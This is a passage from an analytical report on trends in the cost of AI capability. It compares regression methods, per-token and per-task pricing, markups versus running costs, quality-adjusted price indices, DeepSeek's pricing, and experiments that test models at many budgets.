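| Orthogonal | 1.99 months | 65 times | 1.41 months | 365 times |
| Inverse | 1.67 months | 146 times | 1.03 months | about 3,200 times |

Ordinary regression fits the line that minimises squared errors in log cost, while inverse regression minimises squared errors in the date. Orthogonal regression (also called Deming regression) allows for errors in both, and the analyst must choose their relative size. The usual summary of the WeirdML result as costs halving about every two months comes from the orthogonal fit.

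The three methods would agree if all the points were on a line. The inverse halving time divided by the ordinary one always equals R², the share of the variation that the line explains. R² is 0.70 for WeirdML but 0.42 for Aider Polyglot, which had results for only about a year and lacked many small, cheap models.

Ordinary regression is the right choice for detecting jumps because the analyst knows the release dates, and ordinary regression estimates the expected price on a given date. An analyst who used the inverse rate from Aider Polyglot would expect prices to fall 3,200-fold in a year and would miss almost any real jump.

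Sampling every month also changes the estimated rate of decline, because it counts the months in which no cheaper model appeared, while Epoch AI used only the dates of new record lows. On HumanEval, the price of GPT-4's score last reached a record low in July 2024, and fitting only the record lows gives a 37-fold fall per year. Monthly sampling up to January 2025 lowers this to about 26-fold. But it raises the rate for GPT-4o's score on MATH-500 from about 700-fold to about 1,900-fold, because it gives more weight to the prices on either side of the early drop.

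Sampling prices monthly adds points to the regression without adding evidence. A price that stays the same for six months counts as six points, and neighbouring score levels often have the same cheapest model, so a standard error that treats the points as independent would be far too small.

The WeirdML costs may also differ from what the models cost at release. Most of the runs took place in the summer of 2025, and the analysis assigned their costs to the models' original release dates. Companies rarely change the price of an existing closed model, but several providers compete to host open models, whose prices may have fallen since release. This matters mainly for 2025, when open models began to set records.

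### Price per token and price per task

Epoch AI's trends use the price of a token, whereas the WeirdML trends use the cost of a task, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses. If token prices fall tenfold but a model uses five times as many tokens, the cost of a task falls by only half. Reasoning models have made this effect large. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of generated-token cost.

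A model with a lower price per token can cost more per answer. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a competition problem about a lottery to GPT-5.2, priced at $14 per million output tokens, and Gemini 3 Flash, priced at $3. Both answered correctly. GPT-5.2 wrote 1,023 tokens, 461 of them reasoning, and its output cost about 1.4 cents. Gemini wrote 12,335 tokens, 11,749 of them reasoning, and its output cost about 3.7 cents.

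Running all nine benchmarks in the study cost $643 with Gemini 3 Flash and $527 with GPT-5.2, though Gemini's listed price was 78% lower. Chen and colleagues compared every pair among eight models on each benchmark. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower listed price cost more to run. Excluding the cost of reasoning tokens reduced the average number of these reversals per benchmark from 6.1 to 1.8. In a later version of the study, with 12 tasks, the share of reversals was 32%.

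In a reversal, the model with more expensive tokens isn't necessarily more efficient, because it may also get fewer answers right. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues ran each model at a single reasoning setting and analysed cost separately from quality. Calculating the price of a fixed score requires considering cost and quality together.

The same text can become a different number of tokens in different models. In *Switchcraft* (2026), Qwen-3.5-9B had a lower listed price than GPT-5-nano but cost 29% more per query, even though it wrote no reasoning tokens. Part of the difference came from its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, which produced about twice as many tokens from the same input.

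Progress can also come from using fewer tokens, in which case token prices alone can make efficiency seem to get worse. In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The cost fell only roughly threefold, so the price per token must have risen almost threefold.

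Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its 2025 study for this reason. For six of the trends on ordinary models, it compared the token price with the cost of running the benchmark. The two fell at similar rates. In the trend where they differed most, the token price fell by a factor of 400 a year and the cost of running the benchmark fell by a factor of 200. The per-token trends are therefore a reasonable baseline for the ordinary models they include, but not for the reasoning models that now lead most benchmarks.

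### The cost of a correct answer

Buyers also pay for failed attempts. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, built this into their measure, the expected cost of getting one correct answer from model m to problem p:

v(m, p) = C(m, p) / R(m, p)

Cost-of-pass is C/R, where C is the cost of one attempt and R is its chance of success, because the model needs 1/R attempts on average to succeed. An attempt that costs $0.10 and succeeds 20% of the time has a cost-of-pass of $0.50, which is more than the $0.33 for an attempt that costs $0.30 and succeeds 90% of the time. If a model never succeeds, its cost-of-pass is infinite.

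The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the buyer recognises a correct answer for free. In business, checking answers is often a large part of the cost. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* recommends a similar ratio, cost per successful task, but adds employee time, human review and rework to the cost.

Erol and colleagues then calculated a frontier cost for each problem, which is the lowest cost-of-pass among all the models and a human expert, whose pay they estimated for each benchmark. They averaged this cost over the problems. The average is lower than any single model could achieve, because each problem goes to whichever model solves it most cheaply, and a real buyer rarely knows in advance which model that is.

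Including the expert keeps the cost frontier finite when every model fails, but it also means the frontier can fall steeply when a model solves problems that earlier models couldn't, even if no attempt gets cheaper. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, the average cost fell from $14.01 with GPT-4o and the expert available to $2.03 with o3-mini and the expert. Nearly all of the $14.01 is the expert's pay, because GPT-4o solves few of these problems.

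Erol and colleagues estimated that the frontier cost halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024 between May 2024 and February 2025. They fitted a curve, a × e^(−bt) + c, that declines towards a floor of c, and the halving times apply only to the part of the cost above that floor. The nine months of data cover little more than one halving on AIME. On the simpler and more knowledge-based tasks, the cost fell sharply at first and then levelled off, so a single yearly rate would describe the decline poorly.

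Their most useful test for the study of jumps was to remove a whole class of models and see how much higher the frontier would be without it. Lightweight models here are those that cost less than $1 per million tokens. The table gives the percentage by which each class lowers the frontier cost, compared with a market that has only the other two classes and the expert:

| Class | Two-digit addition | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
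|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | 93.5% | 33.7% | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| Large | 0.0% | 33.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Reasoning | 0.0% | 49.9% | 74.4% | 81.0% |

Without reasoning models, an AIME answer would cost 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.3 times as much. Prompting techniques reduced the cost far less. Taking a majority vote of three or four answers did not lower the frontier cost on any of the six benchmarks, which suggests that the gains came from the models themselves.

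A strong class can still get a low percentage. If two classes were equally good and cheap, removing either one would change nothing, so both would get 0%. The percentages also contain no information about timing. Calling reasoning models a jump would require showing that a 5.3-fold saving was more than the trend predicted for their release dates, but the data from before their release cover only a few months.

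### Matching the baseline to the score

If the price falls by a factor of 9 a year, a tenfold drop takes just over a year. At a factor of 40 a year it takes seven and a half months, and at a factor of 900 it takes four months. The same price cut can therefore be far ahead of one trend and behind another.

Epoch AI's own series make this concrete. Suppose that, three months after the last record in each of three series, a new model reaches the required score for one-tenth of the record price. The prediction interval described earlier, which allows for scatter and for uncertainty in the fitted line, gives the following results:

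| Series | Trend per year | New model is cheaper than trend by | Needed for a jump at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU | 9 times | 6 times | 4 times |
| GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond | 40 times | 2.4 times | about 180 times |
| GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond | 900 times | 3 times | almost 300 times |

The new model is a jump only in the first series. The other two have steeper trends, but a jump is harder to detect in them mainly because their prices are more scattered and they have few data points. Record prices typically differ from the trend line by a factor of 1.5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU, compared with a factor of 4 for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond. No plausible release could pass a threshold of 180 times, so these series are of little use for testing a single model.

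Using an average rate for every score would not solve the problem, because the result depends on which average is used. If prices are assumed to fall by a factor of 50 a year, Epoch AI's median, instead of 9, the new model in the MMLU series is only about 4 times cheaper than expected, which is borderline. With a16z's rule of a factor of ten a year, it still passes easily.

For a new high score, an analyst must use the rate from a lower score, which is also risky. Epoch AI's results suggest that even a nearby score can be a poor substitute. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a 50% score fell by a factor of 47 per year, while the price of a 53% score fell by a factor of 900 per year. Both series end with Phi 4, but the first begins six months earlier, so the gap between the rates probably reflects the different starting dates more than the three-point difference in score. It is safer to use several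 nearby thresholds over the same period and treat the spread between their rates as part of the uncertainty.

### Where the data end

None of these regressions includes a model released in 2026. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives the period of the price study as April 2023 to March 2025, and the newest model to set a record in that study is Gemini 2.0 Flash, from February 2025. The cost-of-pass data also end in February 2025, and the WeirdML analysis ends in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, reports that AI chip performance per dollar grows 49% a year but gives no rate for the price of a fixed score.

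Epoch AI's latest estimate, from February 2026, is that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of "very roughly" 5–10 a year. This is much lower than its 2025 median and matches the range in *The Price of Progress* (2025). The threefold fall on FrontierMath in eight months equals a factor of about 5 a year. Epoch AI now considers its 2025 study less than ideal evidence because the study left out reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to contamination and to developers tuning models for benchmarks. For a reasoning model released in 2026, a factor of 5–10 a year is the better starting point, but it is a rough judgement with no published measure of scatter, which a test for jumps also needs.

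Better data are accumulating. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* charts the cost per task and the output price per token at fixed capability levels. Artificial Analysis began reporting cost per task for every model in June 2026. Its review of 2025 found that the cost of every intelligence level had kept falling (Artificial Analysis (2026)). A talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* used the firm's data to put the fall at 10 to 100 times within 6 to 18 months. Those figures imply an annual fall of anywhere from about 5 to 10,000 times, which is too wide a range to serve as a baseline.

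Releases in 2026 show that prices are still falling, but the size of the fall depends on the rules for counting them. In the summer, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, OpenAI cut the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens. Epoch AI's method would record this as a new price for an old model, so the price of a fixed score can fall fivefold without any new technology. The mid-priced GPT-5.6 Terra could not set a record low price at any score when it came out, because Luna or Sol either scored higher at no extra cost or matched it for less at each of Terra's effort settings, according to Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026).

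In September, OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matched GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price, as quoted in eChai Ventures' *AI agents · How Founders Use AI*. If the threshold is slightly below Astra's score, the price fell fivefold soon after Astra's release, much faster than a trend of a fivefold to tenfold drop per year. Sol doesn't qualify if the threshold is Astra's exact score, so the price of that score did not fall.

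## Separating falling costs from shrinking profit margins

A model's posted price includes the cost of running it and the provider's markup, and only the cost reflects efficiency. When OpenAI cut the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna fivefold in the summer of 2026, outsiders could not tell how much of the cut came from lower running costs and how much from a smaller profit margin.

### Price as cost times markup

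The price P of a million tokens is the running cost C times a markup M. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

change in ln P = change in ln C + change in ln M

The margin, as a share of the price, is 1 − 1/M, so a markup of 2 is a margin of 50% and a markup of 5 is a margin of 80%. Three invented cases show how far price and cost can diverge:

| | Price | Running cost | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
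| Price war | $10 → $2 | $2 → $1.60 | 5 → 1.25 |
| Better technique, saving passed on | $10 → $2 | $5 → $1 | 2 → 2 |
| Better technique, saving kept as profit | $10 → $10 | $5 → $1 | 2 → 10 |

The first two cases look the same in a price record, although the running cost fell only 1.25-fold in the price war. In the third case, a fivefold technical advance does not change the price.

A provider that charges five times its cost can cut its price fivefold before it sells at a loss, and it can do so only once. The thousandfold fall in price that a16z found over three years therefore cannot have come mainly from shrinking margins. Over a few months, however, a fivefold cut would look like a level shift, because it exceeds the fourfold threshold calculated earlier for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU.

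Ordinary differences in markup distort the test's results less, because the scatter of past prices already includes them. The test gives wrong results when a new model's markup is unusual by past standards.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V4 Pro model on 24 April 2026 at $3.48 per million output tokens. Three days later, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75% and slashes API cache costs* (2026), it announced a 75% discount that lowered the price to $0.87. DeepSeek made the new price permanent in May, but Zieminski (2026) found in *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* that some price trackers still listed the old price, four times the new one, in August.

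Running costs can also fall after a release, because engineers keep improving the software that runs the model. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked V4 Pro on Nvidia's B200 chips. For the same electrical power, the chips produced about 1.7 times as many tokens after six weeks, with no change to the model or the hardware. But running costs are very unlikely to fall fourfold within three days, so most of DeepSeek's price cut probably came from a smaller markup.

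### Removing competition and hardware from the trend

Hans Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT tried to isolate technical progress in *The Price of Progress*, the study behind the estimate of a 5- to 10-fold fall per year. They collected archived Artificial Analysis price pages from April 2024 to November 2025 and took the lowest price any provider charged for each model. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs to get the cost of a whole run.

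They used three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified. GPQA Diamond had the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models, and SWE-bench Verified the least, with 21 prices for 19 models. The pooled regression was

ln(cost of run) = a + b × logit(score) − g × t

where g is the yearly rate of decline at a fixed score. The main sample left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost.

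To remove the effect of competition, the researchers reran the regression on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a host charges much more than its costs, another can undercut it, so prices should stay close to running costs. They then divided the result by 1.43 to account for better hardware, based on an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year.

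| Benchmark | Models | Prices | Fall per year | 90% interval | After removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Frontier, all | 53 | 5.3 times | 2.4–11.5 | 3.7 times |
| GPQA Diamond | Frontier, open only | 35 | 4.6 times | 2.2–9.6 | 3.2 times |
| GPQA Diamond | Every open model | 72 | 1.2 times | 0.6–2.4 | 0.85 times |
| Mock AIME | Frontier, all | 42 | 11.7 times | 5.3–25.9 | 8.2 times |
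| Mock AIME | Frontier, open only | 30 | 4.7 times | 1.9–11.3 | 3.3 times |
| Mock AIME | Every open model | 55 | 2.7 times | 1.4–5.2 | 1.9 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | Frontier, all | 13 | 4.7 times | 0.7–32.2 | 3.3 times |

The study's best-known result, that better techniques cut the cost of a given score about 3-fold a year, comes from the two rows for open models on the frontier. The choice of hardware estimate hardly affects this result. If hardware performance per dollar rose 49% a year, as Epoch AI more recently estimated, both rows would come to 3.1.

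The choice of models matters much more. Among all open models on GPQA Diamond, the cost of a given score fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than the gain from hardware alone. Gundlach and colleagues suggest many developers aim for speed or abilities that these benchmarks do not measure. The selection rule probably contributes too, since a model enters the frontier sample only if it beats all earlier ones on score or cost, which is easier for early models.

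The study estimates the effect of shrinking margins by dividing the trend for closed models by the trend for open ones. The table allows a rough version of this, with all frontier models in place of closed ones. On the mock AIME, the ratio is 11.7/4.7, or a factor of about 2.5 per year. But if the two estimates were independent, a 90% interval for the ratio would run from about 0.8 to 8, which is consistent with no change in margins. On GPQA Diamond, the ratio is only 1.15.

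A second method sorted models into bands by GPQA Diamond score and tracked the cheapest model in each. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold in the lowest. In the 40% to 60% band, the cost dropped suddenly, but not among open models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the drop to competition, and also say the trend line fits this band badly.

In an earlier post, the same team (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues) controlled for hardware differently, mostly by using the prices that hosts charged for old and new models in May 2025. All the models were then running on current hardware, so better chips could not explain the price differences. Among the cheapest open models in three score bands on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, prices fell by a factor of 7 to 28 a year, with a geometric mean of 11.8. A regression on all open models with mid-range scores gave a factor of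 3 to 4. The estimate therefore varies from roughly 3 to 12 depending on the method.

Although the cost of reaching a fixed score falls over time, *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running the record-setting model rises by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, frontier models improved by 1.30 a year on the logit scale, but by only 0.68 when the regression held cost fixed, so about half of the apparent progress was associated with higher spending. On the mock AIME, the figures are 2.6 and 2.2, so most of that progress did not depend on spending more.

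### How thin are the hosts' margins?

The estimate for open models assumes that competition keeps their prices close to cost, but direct measurements suggest that the gap can be large. In May 2025, the SGLang Team, which develops free software for running language models, tested DeepSeek-V3 on 96 Nvidia H100 chips. The team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) puts the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about one-fifth of what DeepSeek charged.

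Each machine had eight chips and generated 22,300 tokens a second, or about 80 million an hour. At $0.20 per million, that comes to $16 an hour, or $2 per chip. But the team tested reading the input and generating the output separately, each as if the other stage had unlimited capacity, so the $0.20 covers only the chips that generate output. It also holds only if the machines are always busy. A real host has quiet hours, staff to pay and spare capacity for busy periods, so its markup over its full costs would be well below 5.

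Hosts also charge very different prices for the same model. The price tracker LLM Reference lists V4 Pro at $0.87 per million output tokens from DeepSeek, $3.38 from Novita and $3.48 from Fireworks. The Fireworks price matches DeepSeek's original list price, which suggests that hosts may copy the developer's price instead of setting prices from their own costs. Sacra's *Fireworks AI* estimates that Fireworks has a gross margin of about 50%, which means it charges about twice its direct costs. That margin is lower than a typical software company's but not thin.

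Some of the variation in price reflects differences in speed. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists a later version of the model at $3.96 per million output tokens for an immediate answer, $2.97 for a delayed one and $1.98 for one within 24 hours. Gundlach and colleagues chose the cheapest host for each model partly in the hope of comparing services of similar speed.

Their estimate of the trend can still be accurate when margins are high, however, as long as the markup stays constant. If every host always charged five times its costs, prices and costs would fall at the same rate. A markup that changed during the study would distort the estimate. If the typical markup on open models fell from four times costs to two over the 19 months of data, that alone would lower prices 1.55-fold a year, and the 3.2-fold technical gain on GPQA Diamond would shrink to about 2.1-fold. There is no public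 data on hosts' margins over time to rule this out.

### A price index for the whole market

Statistical agencies have long separated price changes from quality changes in products such as computers. Louis Zhu applied their methods to AI in *The Price of Intelligence*, using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. The simplest method, a matched-model index, follows the price of each existing model from month to month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, this index fell about 7% a year (0.07 on the log scale).

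A matched-model index misses most of the improvement in this market. Developers rarely reprice old models, and a new one often costs about as much as the weaker model it replaces. Zhu therefore also used a hedonic index, which adjusts for quality with a regression:

ln(price) = a + β × capability + δ(month)

The capability measure combines 4,605 benchmark scores in much the same way as the ECI. The coefficient β measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and the month effects δ track the price of a fixed level of capability. This price index fell by 0.51 log points a year, or about 40%, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89. The average posted price rose by 0.07 log points a year, so the whole decline came from the rising capability of the models on sale.

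The decline was also uneven. February and September 2025 together account for half of it. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered the data in February, and small versions of GPT-5 entered in September. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

A fall of 0.51 is only 1.7-fold a year, far less than 5- to 10-fold. An index of all models should fall more slowly than a frontier, but even the frontier fell slowly in these data. The lowest price per token fell 1.6-fold a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and 2.3-fold among those above the 75th percentile. Zhu measured the price of a token, whereas *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of a run, and the periods only partly overlap. Still, an analyst who expects token prices to fall 5-fold a year in 2026 may be using too steep a trend, which would make a real jump easy to miss.

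An earlier version of the study estimated the decline at 0.73 a year. Its data ended in August 2026, the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones, and the index fell sharply that month. But the median price change was zero for the 203 models with prices in both July and August. The fall came from the change of source, so Zhu ended the main series in July.

### How an audit of the benchmarks changed the index

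The capability scale depends on ten benchmarks, called anchors, that link older models to newer ones. Zhu checked whether recent models did better on each anchor than their overall capability predicted. Higher scores than predicted could mean that the questions had leaked into training data. Six of the nine anchors the check could cover behaved differently for models from different years. This is consistent with leaked questions but does not prove a leak, since models from different years differ in other ways too.

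Removing the six suspect anchors barely changed the ranking of models. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998. The effect on the price index was much larger, but it depended on how Zhu handled the error in the capability estimates:

| Treatment of error in capability | Yearly fall in log price, all anchors | Without the six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws (the method chosen in advance) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
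| Regression calibration (uncertain estimates pulled towards the average) | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Estimates taken as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

With the method chosen in advance, the difference of 0.17 could be due to chance, because its interval (−0.32 to 0.67) includes zero. In the other two rows, removing the anchors cut the estimated decline by more than half.

The index can change this much because it depends on the distances between models, whereas a ranking depends only on their order. Removing the six anchors made little difference to the rise in average capability of the models on sale, which was 1.55 standard deviations instead of 1.48 in the last row. But it changed the gaps between models on sale at the same time relative to that rise. The typical extra price for one standard deviation of capability fell by about half, from 1.00 to 0.48 on the log scale. A frontier that uses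 a capability index has the same weakness, because the size of a jump also depends on the distances between models.

Zhu could not establish whether the quality-adjusted price of a completed task fell. The 13-month version of the index fell by 0.48 a year and the pooled version rose by 0.31, but both intervals include zero. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis counted the tokens per task only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. The task prices also cover only 14 of the 87 models on the frontier that Epoch AI's Emberson and Roodman published in 2026, so Zhu cannot use them to test Emberson and Roodman's estimate of a roughly 13-fold annual fall since 2023.

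The quality-adjusted index does not separate cost from margin because it follows list prices. Zhu points out that these may be far from cost in a market with subsidies and strategic pricing.

### When a high price looks like inefficiency

Du's DEA study, which put only two one-cent models on the frontier, shows how treating prices as costs can mislead. Du concluded from an average efficiency score of 0.087 that the typical model costs 11.5 times as much as an efficient equivalent.

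The scores by company follow the same pattern. Liquid, which made both frontier models, averaged 0.78 and Meta averaged 0.26. In a separate comparison for late 2025, OpenAI scored 0.12 and Anthropic 0.04. Du attributes the low scores of closed providers to their premium prices rather than worse technology. That explanation is sensible, but it means the scores do not measure technical efficiency.

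Constant returns rank models by quality per dollar, and price almost completely determines the order because it varies far more than measured quality. The quality measure is a rough composite with values from 35 to 95, so the best model scores less than three times as high as the worst. Input prices ranged from $0.01 to $150, a factor of 15,000.

Margins also affect Du's explanation of why prices fell. Du's breakdown attributes −0.9% of the decline to graphics chips and 103.7% to a residual, which is whatever the other terms don't explain. Du interprets the residual as better software and model design, but it would also include any reduction in providers' profit margins. Any such reduction would also be included in the fourfold rise in the Malmquist index during 2024, the year Du says a price war began.

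### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3, a conventional language model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, in January 2025. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1, about 27 times as much. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* describes R1 as mostly a little less capable than o1 but ahead of nearly everything else on many reasoning tasks.

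This was far ahead of the price trend. OpenAI had introduced o1-preview at $15 only four months earlier, and prices that fall tenfold per year fall by a factor of 2.2 in four months. But reasoning models had no established price trend of their own, and OpenAI set the starting price when it had almost no competition.

Du argues that the gap reflects market power, since no company could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. According to Second Thoughts, margins probably don't explain a gap this large, because OpenAI's margins did not seem very large in the past, and DeepSeek probably did become more efficient.

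DeepSeek's own figures help decide between these views. The company put the cost of running V3 and R1 at $87,072 a day, assuming that each chip rents for $2 an hour. Charging R1's prices for every token would have brought in $562,027 a day, about 6.5 times that cost, according to The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential*. Actual revenue was much lower because DeepSeek charged less for V3 than for R1, gave free access to its website and app, and offered discounts at night, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*.

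If R1's markup was the same for input and output, its input tokens cost about 8.5 cents per million to process. The throughput that the SGLang Team measured for V3 gives the same figure at $2 per chip-hour. If o1 had been equally cheap to run, OpenAI would have been charging about 176 times its cost, a margin of 99.4%. That is hard to believe, so R1 was almost certainly much cheaper to run than o1. How much cheaper depends on OpenAI's markup, which is not public. If OpenAI's markup was the same as R1's, o1 cost 27 times as much to run. If OpenAI charged 20 times its cost, o1 cost about 9 times as much.

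Much of the public reaction concerned a different number, the $5.5–6 million that DeepSeek reportedly spent on training V3. Training is a one-time expense and not part of the cost of answering a question. The figure also covers only V3's training, leaving out the research and experiments behind it and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which would have cost around $1 billion.

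In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei argued that V3's training cost was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". He estimated that the cost of training a model of given ability falls about 4-fold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should by then have cost 3 to 4 times less to train. V3 was also weaker than those models, which he estimated was worth another factor of 2 in training cost. Together, the two factors mean that a model like V3 could be about 8 times cheaper to train than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost "a few $10M's", without departing from the trend.

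The calculation is a good example of how to test for a jump, because it compares the saving with an expected saving and adjusts for quality. Its inputs are weak, however. Amodei presented the 4-fold rate as a guess, and the published estimate that the essay cites, from 2020, is 1.68-fold. The essay also says that V3 matched American models 7 to 10 months older. Over that time, a 4-fold yearly rate gives a saving of 2.2 to 3.2 times, not 3 to 4:

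| Assumed yearly rate | Expected saving after 7–10 months | With the factor of 2 for lower quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.2–3.2 times | 4.5–6.3 times |
| 1.68-fold | 1.4–1.5 times | 2.7–3.1 times |

If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million to train, V3 was 5 times cheaper at $6 million, which is on trend in the first row and somewhat ahead of trend in the second. If Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 was 8.3 times cheaper and ahead of trend in both rows. Even then, V3 was only about three times cheaper than the slower trend predicts, so the claim that it was no great breakthrough in training cost is better supported than the claim that it was on trend at best.

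Amodei ran Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, and was arguing for restrictions on chip exports to China. Anthropic had not published Sonnet's exact training cost, so readers could not check the comparison. *Anthropic CEO*, a critical reply on Hugging Face, objects that the version of Sonnet that outperformed V3 at coding was newer than the essay implied. If so, the gap was shorter than 7 to 10 months, which left less time for costs to fall and would make V3's saving more unusual.

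The argument also concerns only training. V3 could be on trend in training cost while R1 was far ahead of trend in price.

### What can stand in for cost

Providers rarely publish their running costs, so analysts need something else to check prices against. One option is the number of active parameters, which are the parameters a model uses to produce each token. Gundlach and colleagues explain that both the calculations and the data a chip must fetch from memory grow with this number. A new model that matches an old one's score with a quarter of the active parameters is probably cheaper to run, whatever its price.

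Active parameter counts can make some models look cheaper to run than they are. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. But different tokens use different parts of the model, so a host serving many users at once may have to load nearly all of it, according to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025). The active parameter count also leaves out how many tokens the model writes, so the analyst should multiply it by the tokens used per task.

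Hardware time is closer to the real cost. An analyst runs the model on known chips, measures the tokens per second and multiplies the time by a rental rate. Shan and colleagues put V4 Pro at $0.156 per million output tokens in June 2026, on Nvidia's GB300 system at 50 tokens per second per user. V3 had cost $0.20 on H100 chips a year earlier. The chips and test conditions differ, so these two figures are not a fair measure of progress in the models. To compare two models, the analyst has to run them on the same hardware, at the same speed and with equally mature software. On AMD's MI355X chips, for example, V4 Pro's throughput rose more than 100-fold within a month, mainly because the first version of the software barely worked.

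Prices from several hosts are easier to collect. If one host sells both the old and the new model with the same markup, the markup cancels out:

P(new) / P(old) = C(new) / C(old)

A similar ratio at several independent hosts is better evidence of a real saving than a low price from the developer alone. The evidence is weaker if the hosts copy the developer's prices, as Fireworks may have done with V4 Pro.

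Most of these checks require open weights. For closed models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, outsiders can count the tokens that a model uses, but they cannot see its parameters, time it on their own chips or compare independent hosts. They can therefore verify that such a model uses a third as many tokens for the same work, but if its price per token falls to a third, only the provider knows whether its costs fell too.

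## Experiments that run models at many budgets

Outsiders cannot see what a closed model costs to run, but they can cap the tokens or dollars it uses on a task. They record its score, then repeat the test with a higher cap. The results form a budget curve, which shows the model's score at each budget.

A published score is a single point on this curve, and readers often cannot tell which point. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) looked at 61 sources of benchmark results, including model announcements and leaderboards, and found that 42 did not report a token limit and 57 did not report a cost limit.

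Suppose an old model scores 40% with $1 per task and its successor scores 70% with $100. The 30-point gain could come from a better model, a bigger budget or both. If the old model scores 60% at $100 per task, 20 of the 30 points came from the bigger budget, and the new model leads by only 10 points at that budget.

### Two models whose curves cross

METR has catalogued the ways to reduce a budget curve to one number. Three of them matter most here:

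score at fixed spending = the score a model gets with a chosen budget

spending at fixed score = the smallest budget with which a model gets a chosen score

returns to spending = the points a model gains for each tenfold increase in budget

Most benchmarks report a score at a fixed level of spending. The fixed-score price is the lowest spending needed to reach a given score with any model on sale. A budget curve plots a model's score against its budget. Returns to spending is the slope of that curve when the budget is on a log scale, where many budget curves are roughly straight.

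In the example, suppose that the old model gains 10 points for each tenfold increase and the new one gains 20:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Score with $1 per task | 40% | 30% |
| Score with $100 per task | 60% | 70% |
| Spending needed for 45% | $3.16 | $5.62 |
| Spending needed for 65% | $316 | $56 |
| Gain per tenfold increase | 10 points | 20 points |

The curves cross at $10, where both models score 50%. The old model scores higher at budgets below $10, so an analyst who compares scores at $1 will rank it first, even though the new model is 5.6 times cheaper for reaching a score of 65%. The efficiency frontier follows the higher curve at each budget, so the new model raises the frontier only above $10.

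Crossing curves also make it impossible to say what share of a gain came from spending. If the models are compared at $100, the new one is 10 points ahead, which leaves 20 points of the 30-point gain for spending. If they are compared at $1, the new one is 10 points behind, so spending would account for 40 points, more than the whole gain.

Cost-performance curves also cross in real tests. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 160 accounting tasks with spending caps of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task. The score is the share of an expert's criteria that the model's answer meets. At $1, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led with 47.2%, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8% overall and zero on 39% of the tasks. At $50, Fable 5 was ahead of Muse Spark, with 55.2% against 51.9%. Fable 5 spent an average of $32.36 per run, and Muse Spark spent $5.25.

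Muse Spark is therefore the cheaper way to get 45%, but only Fable 5 reached 55%. The 35-point gap at $1 is far too large to be luck, but the 3-point gap at $50 is much less certain with 160 tasks.

Benchek and colleagues also found that a budget curve has to come from an experiment that varies the cap. Scores rose with the cap, but under any one cap, models tended to score lower on the tasks where they spent more, because hard tasks use more tokens and still fail more often. Someone who only plotted score against spending across tasks might wrongly conclude that spending more lowers scores.

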